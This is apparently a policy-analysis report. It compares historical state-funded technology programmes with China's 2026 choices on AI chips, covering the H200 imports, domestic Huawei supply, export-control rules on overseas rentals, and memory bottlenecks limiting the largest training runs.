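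In 1936 Hitler ordered the economy to be ready for war within four years and demanded that Germany complete its fuel programme in 18 months. He said that the cost of producing such materials was of "no importance". An American military report of 1945 described the programme as "made without regard to cost or orthodox financial considerations".

Little of the construction cost appeared in the government's accounts. The plan called for ten hydrogenation plants at 1,150 million Reichsmarks, about 1.4% of one year's German output, or 0.35% a year over four years. Industry had to raise 574 million of that through its own funds, bank loans, shares and bonds, and government credits supplied only 2% of the 574 million. The state had already forced lignite companies into a combine that had to build synthetic fuel plants at the companies' expense. Drivers paid through the price of gasoline. A government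 that can give such orders may bear a high cost multiple without a large item in its budget.

The programme still ran late. The first plan, in October 1936, called for 36 million barrels of fuel a year by October 1938. Synthetic output was only 10 million barrels in 1938 and did not reach 36 million until 1943, according to *The role of synthetic fuel in World War II Germany* (Becker, 1981). In 1938 Hermann Göring, who ran the plan, raised the target to 88 million barrels, but officials soon cut it to 68 million because steel was short. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, cut back construction again in 1942 because he saw no point in using scarce materials for plants that would take years to finish.

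The fuel was also worse for aircraft. American and British aircraft had 100-octane gasoline by 1939, which gave them 15% more speed, a higher ceiling and, for bombers, a longer range. Germany could make such fuel only by a more complex and expensive method, and its air force did not insist on having it until the end of 1938. German aviation fuel never caught up. Even in a programme supposedly run without regard to cost, the extra expense helped delay an improvement that mattered in combat.

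Germany still got much of what it paid for. Synthetic fuel made up 46% of its oil supply in 1940 and more than half by 1943, and hydrogenation supplied about 95% of its aviation gasoline. Germany could not have fought a long air war without this fuel. But supply remained too small for Hitler's aims, and the need for oil became one of his reasons for invading the Soviet Union in 1941. The programme collapsed only after American bombers attacked the plants in May 1944. By Speer's account, the raids of May and June cut the output of aviation fuel by 90%.

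### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq chose calutrons, an old and inefficient means of enriching uranium, because they were easier to obtain. It began a secret enrichment programme after Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and calutrons, the machines used at the Y-12 plant, were among the methods it used. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors.

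The United States stopped using calutrons for large-scale enrichment soon after the war because gaseous diffusion was much cheaper. According to Wellerstein's figures, by the end of 1945 it had spent $177 million on operating Y-12, the calutron plant, and $54 million on operating K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant. Part of that gap arose because Y-12 had started about a year earlier. By the 1980s other countries were using centrifuges, which need far less electricity than either method.

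Calutrons suited Iraq because their principles were public and it could make many of the parts itself. Export controls concentrated on newer technology, and foreign governments did not expect anyone to go back to calutrons. Saddam Hussein's government was willing to pay for an inferior method. It may have spent up to $10 billion on its whole nuclear programme, but the share that went to calutrons is unclear, so the case gives no reliable cost multiple. When the Gulf War stopped the work in 1991, after almost a decade, Iraq had no weapon, and the calutrons had produced only small amounts of uranium, enriched well below the level needed for a bomb.

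### China after Soviet help ended

China's nuclear weapons programme is the closest political precedent, because a foreign power withdrew technology that China had relied on. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China develop nuclear weapons and to supply a sample bomb. It broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960, during a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Some Chinese leaders wanted to slow the programme to save money. Mao Zedong sided with those who wanted to continue, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

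The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that China's nuclear weapons programme cost 10.7 billion yuan from 1955 to 1964, in 1957 prices. That was about a tenth of China's GDP in 1957, so the programme took a little under 1% of GDP a year over the decade. This share was more than twice the Manhattan Project's at its peak, even though China was much poorer and at peace. The same share of China's GDP today would be about $170 billion a year, almost seven times the extra cost of doing a year of frontier research on inferior chips.

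Nobody knows how much the Soviet withdrawal added to the cost of China's nuclear programme. By 1960 China already had Soviet training and designs, and much of the equipment for its uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had arrived. To save time and money, China put uranium first and delayed the plutonium route, whereas the United States had pursued both at once. A state can keep a project affordable by narrowing it, and China could do so because one working route was enough for a bomb.

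### Programmes that states gave up

Sweden considered building nuclear weapons for about two decades after the Second World War. It had the scientists, its own uranium and a reactor programme designed partly to keep the option open. Cost was one argument against the bomb. The money would have come from the conventional forces, and air force officers who had supported the bomb began to worry about funding for their new aircraft. The ruling Social Democrats were also divided, public opposition grew, and Swedish planners increasingly expected that the United States would not let the Soviet Union conquer Sweden. The government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By then the bomb seemed less useful to Sweden than it had in the 1950s, so even a moderate cost was hard to justify.

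The Soviet program to land on the Moon was short of money early on, while the leadership still wanted it to succeed. The government approved a landing only in 1964, three years after the United States, and divided money and talent among competing design bureaus. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, died in 1966. His engineers never test-fired the complete first stage of the giant N1 rocket on the ground, partly because building the test stand would have taken too much time and money. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. The Americans had landed in 1969, so the Soviet Union could no longer be first, and the government stopped work in 1974. The state had started the program despite tight budgets, which made failure more likely. The failed launches and the loss of the race then led the state to cancel it.

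South Africa expanded its use of the technology that Germany had developed at such expense, while the United States ended a program to support it. In 1980 South Africa opened its second plant for making fuel from coal, because it feared that unfriendly oil producers would cut it off. Becker reports that the country expected to meet half of its needs that way by 1985. The United States set up a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support projects that private industry considered too risky, and closed it in 1986. The Congressional Research Service attributes the closure to lower energy prices, environmental problems, weak administration and lack of support from President Reagan's government.

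The United States could still buy oil, and oil was getting cheaper. South Africa was under an oil embargo, so a lower world price gave it less reason to stop paying extra for a substitute. The two cases suggest that a state will pay a high multiple of the market price for longer when it cannot count on buying the cheaper product, though the countries differed in many other ways.

### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

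A list of famous projects will exaggerate how often states pay, because historians and journalists write more about projects that succeeded than about those that governments rejected as too expensive, many of which left little behind except paperwork. The reasoning also becomes circular if the main evidence that a government thought a project decisive is that it spent heavily on it, because projects it declined to fund would then rarely count as decisive.

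Germany had spent freely on synthetic fuel, which it knew it could make, but it was much less willing to divert labour and materials from a war already under way to an atomic weapon that might not arrive in time. Wellerstein notes that German scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to an industrial atomic programme. A state's decision therefore depends on whether it believes a technology will work soon enough, as well as on how decisive the technology would be if it worked.

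States spend large sums more easily in wartime. The Pentagon later put the American cost of the Second World War at $288 billion, so the Manhattan Project took less than 1% of it. The B-29 bombers that could carry the new weapon cost about $2.5 billion to build, more than the bomb itself. States have also funded such projects in peacetime, including Apollo and the Chinese bomb, in response to threats their leaders felt strongly. The Congressional Research Service considers a perceived threat and a single clear goal the main advantages that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had over energy research, which had to be cheap, clean and commercially useful.

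A state developing frontier AI has a powerful rival, but the race has no comparable endpoint. A country that has tested a bomb has a working weapon, and most of what it spent remains useful. Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plants and equipment that could keep producing weapons material long after 1945. A state that wants to stay at the frontier of AI has to keep spending, because a frontier model falls behind within months and the chips that trained it lose most of their value in a few years.

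Few states have kept spending on a single project at its peak for long. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research rose and then fell quickly in each case. Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and the last landing was in 1972.

The extra $25 billion for a year of research is about 0.13% of China's GDP, which is small beside the shares spent on the famous projects. But the cost of the largest training runs has been on course to grow almost fourfold a year. If research costs grew as fast and the multiple stayed at 3.5, the extra cost would exceed the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP within a year and the average share of China's own bomb programme within a year and a half. After two years it would be about 2% of GDP, more than twice the largest share reported for any of these projects.

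## What extra cost is China accepting now?

China is keeping out Nvidia chips that the US government has been willing to let Nvidia sell there, and the Chinese substitutes cost roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much for the same training work. This is lower than the 3.5 times used so far because the chips on offer are not Nvidia's best. Chinese firms pay most of the difference, with the state covering little of it. Where they can, the firms avoid the substitutes by renting Nvidia chips abroad or buying them at several times the normal price.

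### Half-price electricity

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for AI data centres that used Chinese chips. The discounts came after tech groups complained to regulators about the added cost of domestic chips, according to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* says the government had just banned the use of Nvidia's AI chips, so the firms had not taken on that cost willingly. It also says the ban raised data centres' power use by 30% to 50% compared with the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

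A data centre that uses 1.3 to 1.5 times as much electricity at half the price pays 65% to 75% of its old bill. The subsidy therefore more than covers the cost of the extra power for data centres that get the full discount, at least compared with the H20.

The electricity discount covers much less of the whole penalty. At a multiple of 3.5, a run that would otherwise cost $1 billion costs an extra $2.5 billion. The run uses $140 million to $410 million of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so halving the price saves $70 million to $205 million, or 3% to 8% of the extra cost. The discount may be worth more, because Tom's Hardware puts the discounted price at 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents). If that is half the normal price, the normal price is about 11 cents and the saving is 5% to 15% of the extra cost.

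The provinces also offer cash, reportedly enough to run a data centre for about a year. If that means a year's electricity and the chips last five years, the cash increases the saving by about a fifth.

None of this is expensive for the state. Halving the electricity bill of a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion a year, so doing the same for ten gigawatts would cost less than 0.1% of China's general public spending. Electricity is also the easiest thing for these provinces to subsidise.

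The discount goes to any AI data centre that uses Chinese chips, whether it trains a frontier model or runs a customer service chatbot. It is therefore better evidence of support for Chinese chipmakers than of a willingness to pay for frontier AI.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The H200 is an older Nvidia chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. The United States barred its export to China until 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia sell it to approved customers. Even with an American licence, a chip needs Beijing's separate approval to enter China, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

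By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese import approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the figure to two people familiar with the matter. Chinese tech firms wanted the chips, but Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology. A single cluster of all 600,000 chips, running at 30% utilisation, would complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 33 days.

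Beijing has made exceptions. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. But most of each company's American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them.

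By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources. A training run of Grok 4's size would take more than five years on that many chips. But they could train a model of Kimi K3's size in about three months, so the exceptions are large enough to matter.

They also favour training. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing is therefore pressing firms hardest to use Chinese chips for inference, where the penalty is smallest.

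DeepSeek already serves substantial production traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the system typically began answering in 277 milliseconds and produced about 138 tokens per second for each user. Most of the input came from a cache, which makes the task easier, and DeepSeek did not report costs. The same software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This deployment is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer finds Huawei's chips usable for inference, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek would choose them for a major training run.

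### What the refusal costs

The cost multiple here should compare Huawei's chips with the H200, because that is the chip Beijing is turning down. On Cunningham's figures, a K3-size training run takes about 59 million chip-hours on Huawei's 950DT. On H200s at 30% utilisation, it would take about 23 million. One H200 therefore does the training work of about 2.6 Huawei chips, which together cost $52,000 at the assumed price of $20,000 each.

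In the autumn of 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost around 2 million yuan in mainland China, or $36,000 per chip. At that price, the multiple is 1.4. The Huawei price doesn't include a server, so if the server made up a fifth of the $36,000, the multiple would be 1.8. It would be higher still if the 2025 price already included a markup.

Replacing all 600,000 H200s would take about 1.6 million Huawei chips and cost $31 billion. Huawei cannot make nearly that many extra chips soon, so China is giving up much of the computing power rather than paying more for it.

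At $36,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $22 billion. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year for each dollar of equipment, leaving them idle also costs about $5 billion a year. That is twice the extra cost of the largest training run when a state counts only the chips' time. Whoever paid for the chips bears that loss, not the Chinese budget.

These totals, but not the multiple, depend on a stock of 600,000, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China only $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would buy perhaps 80,000 H200s. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stock as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

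Beijing may not be able to choose whether to accept Nvidia's Hopper chips for much longer. In mid-November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them to China, so the chips already in Hong Kong may be most of what Beijing can still accept or refuse.

### Markups on restricted chips

Firms that cannot get official approval have turned to intermediaries. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

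The table compares these prices with the cost of enough 950DTs to do the same training work. It assumes 6.9 yuan to the dollar and eight chips per server, and uses Cunningham's estimate that one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips does as much training work as eight to ten 950DTs.

| Nvidia chip | Price per chip | Cost of equivalent 950DTs | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 in a server, autumn 2025 | $36,000 | $52,000 | 1.4 |
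| H200 card bought by a university, October 2026 | $63,000 | $52,000 | 0.8 |
| H200 in a server, October 2026 | $109,000 | $52,000 | 0.5 |
| Blackwell in a server, October 2026 | $362,000 | $160,000 to $200,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

At these markups, Huawei's chips are cheaper to buy than H200s. A firm that still pays $109,000 for an H200 must expect Huawei's chips to bring other costs, such as those from moving its code, failed runs or a long wait for delivery. For that firm, these costs at least double the effective price of Huawei's chips.

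The markups also show how much some buyers will pay for computing. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300s, a Blackwell chip, costs 20 million yuan ($2.9 million), about nine times the $320,000 its chips would cost at the normal price of $40,000 each. This comparison somewhat overstates the markup, because a server contains more than its chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a markup of $2.8 million, but that is close to the full price of such a server.

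Most of these are asking prices, and EconoTimes notes that the H200 server quote does not confirm a sale. The university's purchase is better documented. In October Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, though the notice did not confirm delivery. But a buyer of two cards may want hardware that runs its existing code. A buyer who needed tens of thousands of chips probably could not get them this way, and probably would not pay nine times the normal price.

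Chinese firms also want weaker Nvidia chips that they can buy legally. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reported that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put Chinese orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could fill at about 1%. Buyers who expect a shortage tend to order more than they need, so the totals probably exaggerate real demand. Even so, firms content with Chinese chips would be unlikely to order this many.

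### The end of cheap rentals abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, which was cheaper than accepting the penalty of training on inferior chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate by the advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), The Information considered Nvidia chips abroad decisive for the development of Kimi K3.

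A developer that rents Nvidia chips pays for the provider's profit and risk, but avoids most of the extra cost of using inferior chips. Kimi K3's developer apparently did much of the work on Nvidia chips, so the model doesn't show that China will pay 3.5 times as much for a strong model.

The United States has now restricted these rentals, though it has not banned them outright. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says its new rule is meant to stop firms getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

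Cornelißen puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. A K3-size run on 750 H100s would take more than three years, so Chinese firms can still rent enough chips at a single site for small experiments but not for a large run. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China.

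A week before the rule took effect, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead to tighter controls. Nvidia had told cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen.

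The effects were quick. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Z.ai was already behind on GLM-5.5, planned for November, and insiders said the restrictions could delay it into 2027. Moonshot warned that without overseas computing the gap between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027.

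The long-term loss could be larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the overseas computing power available to Chinese firms to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. At the same ratio of 2.6 Huawei chips to one H100, buying enough 950DTs to replace just the first million for training would cost about $52 billion.

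### Moving budgets to Chinese chips

China's largest technology companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters story. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia entirely. None of the three companies has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

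Moving a budget is not the same as paying the extra bill. At a multiple of 3.5, if Tencent moved half of a 30 billion yuan budget and spent no more in total, it would get 64% of the computing it had planned. To get all of it, Tencent would have to spend 67.5 billion yuan:

15 billion on Nvidia + (15 billion × 3.5) on Chinese chips = 67.5 billion yuan

Tencent, by contrast, appears to be cutting back. One source expects its overall spending in 2027 to fall below this year's level. Three sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres, which would reduce its capital spending.

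These companies are not planning to increase their budgets, which suggests that they would rather accept less computing than pay several times as much for the same amount. But Reuters' sources also say that domestic chipmakers cannot keep up with demand. This weakens the evidence, because a company has no reason to budget for chips it cannot get, even if it would gladly pay for them.

The costs will fall unevenly across firms. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the investment bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are in the best position because they invested early in domestic data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax own less hardware and may have to rent it from their rivals. These start-ups build some of China's strongest models, so leaving the cost to firms could hurt frontier development more than one would expect from the total spending. The government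 could take on more of the cost if it builds its proposed network of computing hubs.

### Frontier AI or a chip industry

Beijing is keeping out most of Nvidia's H200 chips, accepting slower AI development now in return for more demand for Chinese chips and less dependence on the United States. A government that wanted the best possible model in the next year would let the H200s in, because they would provide enough computing to match the largest known training run, though Huawei would lose some protection. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Hutong Research, so Chinese chipmakers have a lot of business to gain.

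The two aims conflict less over a longer period. Orders from Chinese firms pay for the next generation of Huawei chips and help improve the software. If Beijing expects Washington to cut off supplies eventually, paying 1.4 to 1.8 times as much today is a kind of insurance. The November rule made that expectation look reasonable. Kok and colleagues quote the economist Tan Kong Yam as saying that China has learned it "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

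The exceptions suggest that Beijing also cares about frontier training. It has let firms import some H200s for that purpose, and they could rent Nvidia chips abroad while it pushed them to use Chinese chips at home. As long as firms had both sources of Nvidia chips, protecting the chip industry did not greatly reduce China's ability to train large models. Trade politics may also be a factor, since the US and Chinese governments have bargained over the H200.

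Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s shows that it will accept a higher cost for independence from American suppliers. It is much weaker evidence of what extra cost Beijing would accept for frontier AI if no better chips were available, which depends on how decisive its leaders think the technology is. The rental rule makes the choice harder, because admitting the H200s would now replace some of the computing that firms stand to lose abroad. In late November, Kok and colleagues reported that Beijing was still withholding approval.

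## When can money not buy the missing compute?

Once every available chip has a buyer, a state that offers more money raises the price of chips but not their number. Chinese buyers were close to that point in late 2026. Even so, Huawei's output for the year could support a single training run of about 2×10²⁷ FLOP, roughly four times the size of Grok 4's, if Beijing took all the chips for 100 days. The shortage limits China's total AI work more than its ability to train one very large model.

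### Bidding for a fixed supply

A cost multiple is a useful guide only while sellers can deliver more chips. Huawei will make roughly 320,000 of its Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. If buyers want 500,000, the price rises until they give up on 180,000 of them. A government with a large budget can still get all the chips it wants, but other Chinese buyers then get that many fewer.

By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Prices rose because of a shortage of HBM, some of which Chinese chipmakers now buy on the grey market at several times the normal price. The new quote is almost double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, and would raise the cost multiple for training from 4–5 to 7–10.

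A budget of $10 billion would buy 500,000 of these chips at $20,000 each, or 268,000 at the September price. Huawei will not make 500,000, so the larger purchase was never possible. Suppliers are already moving chips from one use to another. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 this year, partly by handing over chips it had meant to keep for itself.

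### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s on paper. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so it will produce as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei does in the whole year.

Each of Huawei's chips depends on a different memory supply. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's conversion, which counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8 of one.

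| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Less than a sixth of the chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei will then depend on smugglers and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output will stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia almost 100 million.

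These quantities rule out some of the purchases that China's budget could cover. Going by Epoch AI's cost figures, the Colossus 2 data centre holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's output for 2026. Over a few years, China could find the extra $118 billion needed to match a gigawatt site, but it could not spend that money on Huawei chips this year.

### Memory or logic dies

Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, think the main danger is the lithography machines that China already owns. They write in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026) that Huawei is on the verge of making millions of advanced AI chips. In their earlier report, they estimate that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, in 2024 alone. Each can make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, or 216 million for all 90.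 A 7 nm wafer made without EUV needs about 100 passes, so those machines could in theory process about 2 million wafers a year.

Huawei needs far fewer wafers, roughly 100,000 for its entire 2026 output. Each chip contains two dies. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies, of which about 50 work at a yield of 35%. It has room for about 80 of the 910C's larger dies, of which about 14 work at a yield of 18%. Even if the theoretical figure of 2 million wafers were ten times too high, one year's purchases of machines would be enough.

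Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, reach the same conclusion about logic dies from SMIC's factories. They expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so 100,000 wafers would occupy it for about two months. They name memory as the bottleneck, calculating that Huawei could make over 5 million chips in 2026 with enough HBM, but 250,000 to 300,000 with only the 2 million stacks they expected from CXMT.

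Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips on Chinese HBM is close to that but does not independently confirm it, because Epoch AI takes its estimates of CXMT's capacity from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis. Beijing's requests in trade talks are better evidence. Patel and colleagues report that it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

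CXMT's progress since then also suggests that memory is a constraint. In October 2026 it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, within two months, but only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, according to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets about 70%. One source said that CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that a month later no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 may therefore be too high for 2026.

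The two positions are closer than they look. Fedasiuk and Torres treat logic dies as one of three things China needs, along with memory and packaging. China can make the dies now, but it can't turn most of them into accelerators suitable for training until it has enough memory. Once memory is plentiful, lithography could become the limit again. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Huawei could respond by pairing more logic with each gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

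### Full factories and long waits

Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. This seems to contradict the idea that SMIC has spare capacity. SMIC's own figure for the third quarter is 97.3%, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). But that figure covers all of SMIC's factories, and Patel and colleagues estimate that advanced processes account for only about an eighth of the total.

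Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the quarter's unexpectedly strong demand to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These chips support AI accelerators but do not do their calculations, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of whether SMIC could make more logic dies. Beijing could also free capacity by telling SMIC to make fewer phone chips.

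The waiting times are better evidence, because they apply to finished chips whichever part is missing. Zhang Mingxing, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and co-founder of an AI computing company, said in October that buyers take practically every Chinese chip that manufacturers can produce. In JRJ's *多家国产AI芯片公司三季报营收高增* (2026), he explains that demand can grow from week to week while a new factory takes years, and he expects the shortage to ease only in 2028 or 2029.

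### One run on a whole year's chips

Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough upper limit on the largest run that one year of Huawei chips could support. An H100 has a top speed of 989 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the whole of Huawei's 2026 output would complete

880,000 × 989×10¹² × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.3×10²⁷ FLOP

Half of the chips are 950PRs, which read memory at only 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' requests, not to train models. Without the 950PRs, the pool shrinks to 501,000 H100-equivalents and the run to about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP. Excluding them may be too strict, because training depends less on memory speed than generating text does.

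| Assumption | All chips | Without the 950PR |
|---|---|---|
| 30% utilisation, no interruptions | 2.3×10²⁷ | 1.3×10²⁷ |
| The same, with the 950s training in FP8 | 3.6×10²⁷ | 1.7×10²⁷ |
| A quarter of the time lost to failures | 1.7×10²⁷ | 1.0×10²⁷ |
| 60% of the time lost to failures | 0.9×10²⁷ | 0.5×10²⁷ |

In the FP8 row, the 950s run twice as fast, but the 910C does not because it doesn't support that format. Cunningham's estimates for the 950DT imply that about a quarter of the time is lost, and his worst case for Meituan's run was 60%.

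Even the lowest figure in the table matches Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run by mid-2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest undisclosed runs may have reached 2×10²⁷ FLOP, which China could just about match by pooling all its new Huawei chips.

Training on the full pool of chips would be extremely hard. Meituan trained on about 50,000 chips, while this run would use up to 1.5 million, from two generations with different memory. The 30% utilisation figure comes from a cluster far smaller than Meituan's. The full pool would also not exist before early 2027, because the 950DT comes out late in 2026.

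Huawei's customers would have to give up all their new chips for 100 days. The chips would cost about $28 billion at September's prices. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year for each dollar of equipment, 100 days' use of them is worth about $1.8 billion. Beijing could easily pay that in compensation, but the customers could not use it to rent replacements, because nobody has that many spare chips.

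The lost services would matter more. If the November rental rule cut off all overseas computing, DeepSeek and others would have to ration or suspend the services that run on it. If overseas data centres provide about 1 million H100-equivalents, and that is 30% of the computing available to Chinese firms, the total is about 3.3 million. Huawei's 2026 output is about a quarter of that total, and would be over a third of what remained after a full cutoff.

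All of Huawei's 2026 chips, working for a full year, could support one training programme with a final run of about 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP, if that run takes a fifth of the programme's computing. China could therefore supply one frontier programme if it denied these chips to everyone else, but not the several competing programmes it has now.

Money may not be able to buy the missing compute for much longer, because this year's chips use up the last of the stockpiled foreign HBM. At current growth rates, the largest training runs would reach about 5×10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2028. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, all the chips it made in 2028 could together perform about 2.6×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about a twentieth as much. Adding the chips from 2026 and 2027 would narrow the gap but not close it.

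### Training for longer

Stretching the 2.3×10²⁷ FLOP run from 100 days to Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months would reduce its share of Huawei's 2026 output to 38%. Most of Huawei's customers would then keep their chips, but the model would arrive more than five months later.

States with very few chips can also make up for the shortage by training for longer. A 90-day run the size of Kimi K3's would need 27,000 950DTs, or 8% of those Huawei will make in 2026. Iran could afford them, but it would be competing with DeepSeek for chips that Chinese firms already wait more than a year to receive. If Beijing let Iran buy only a third as many, the run would take nine months.

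### Converting a cost multiple into months

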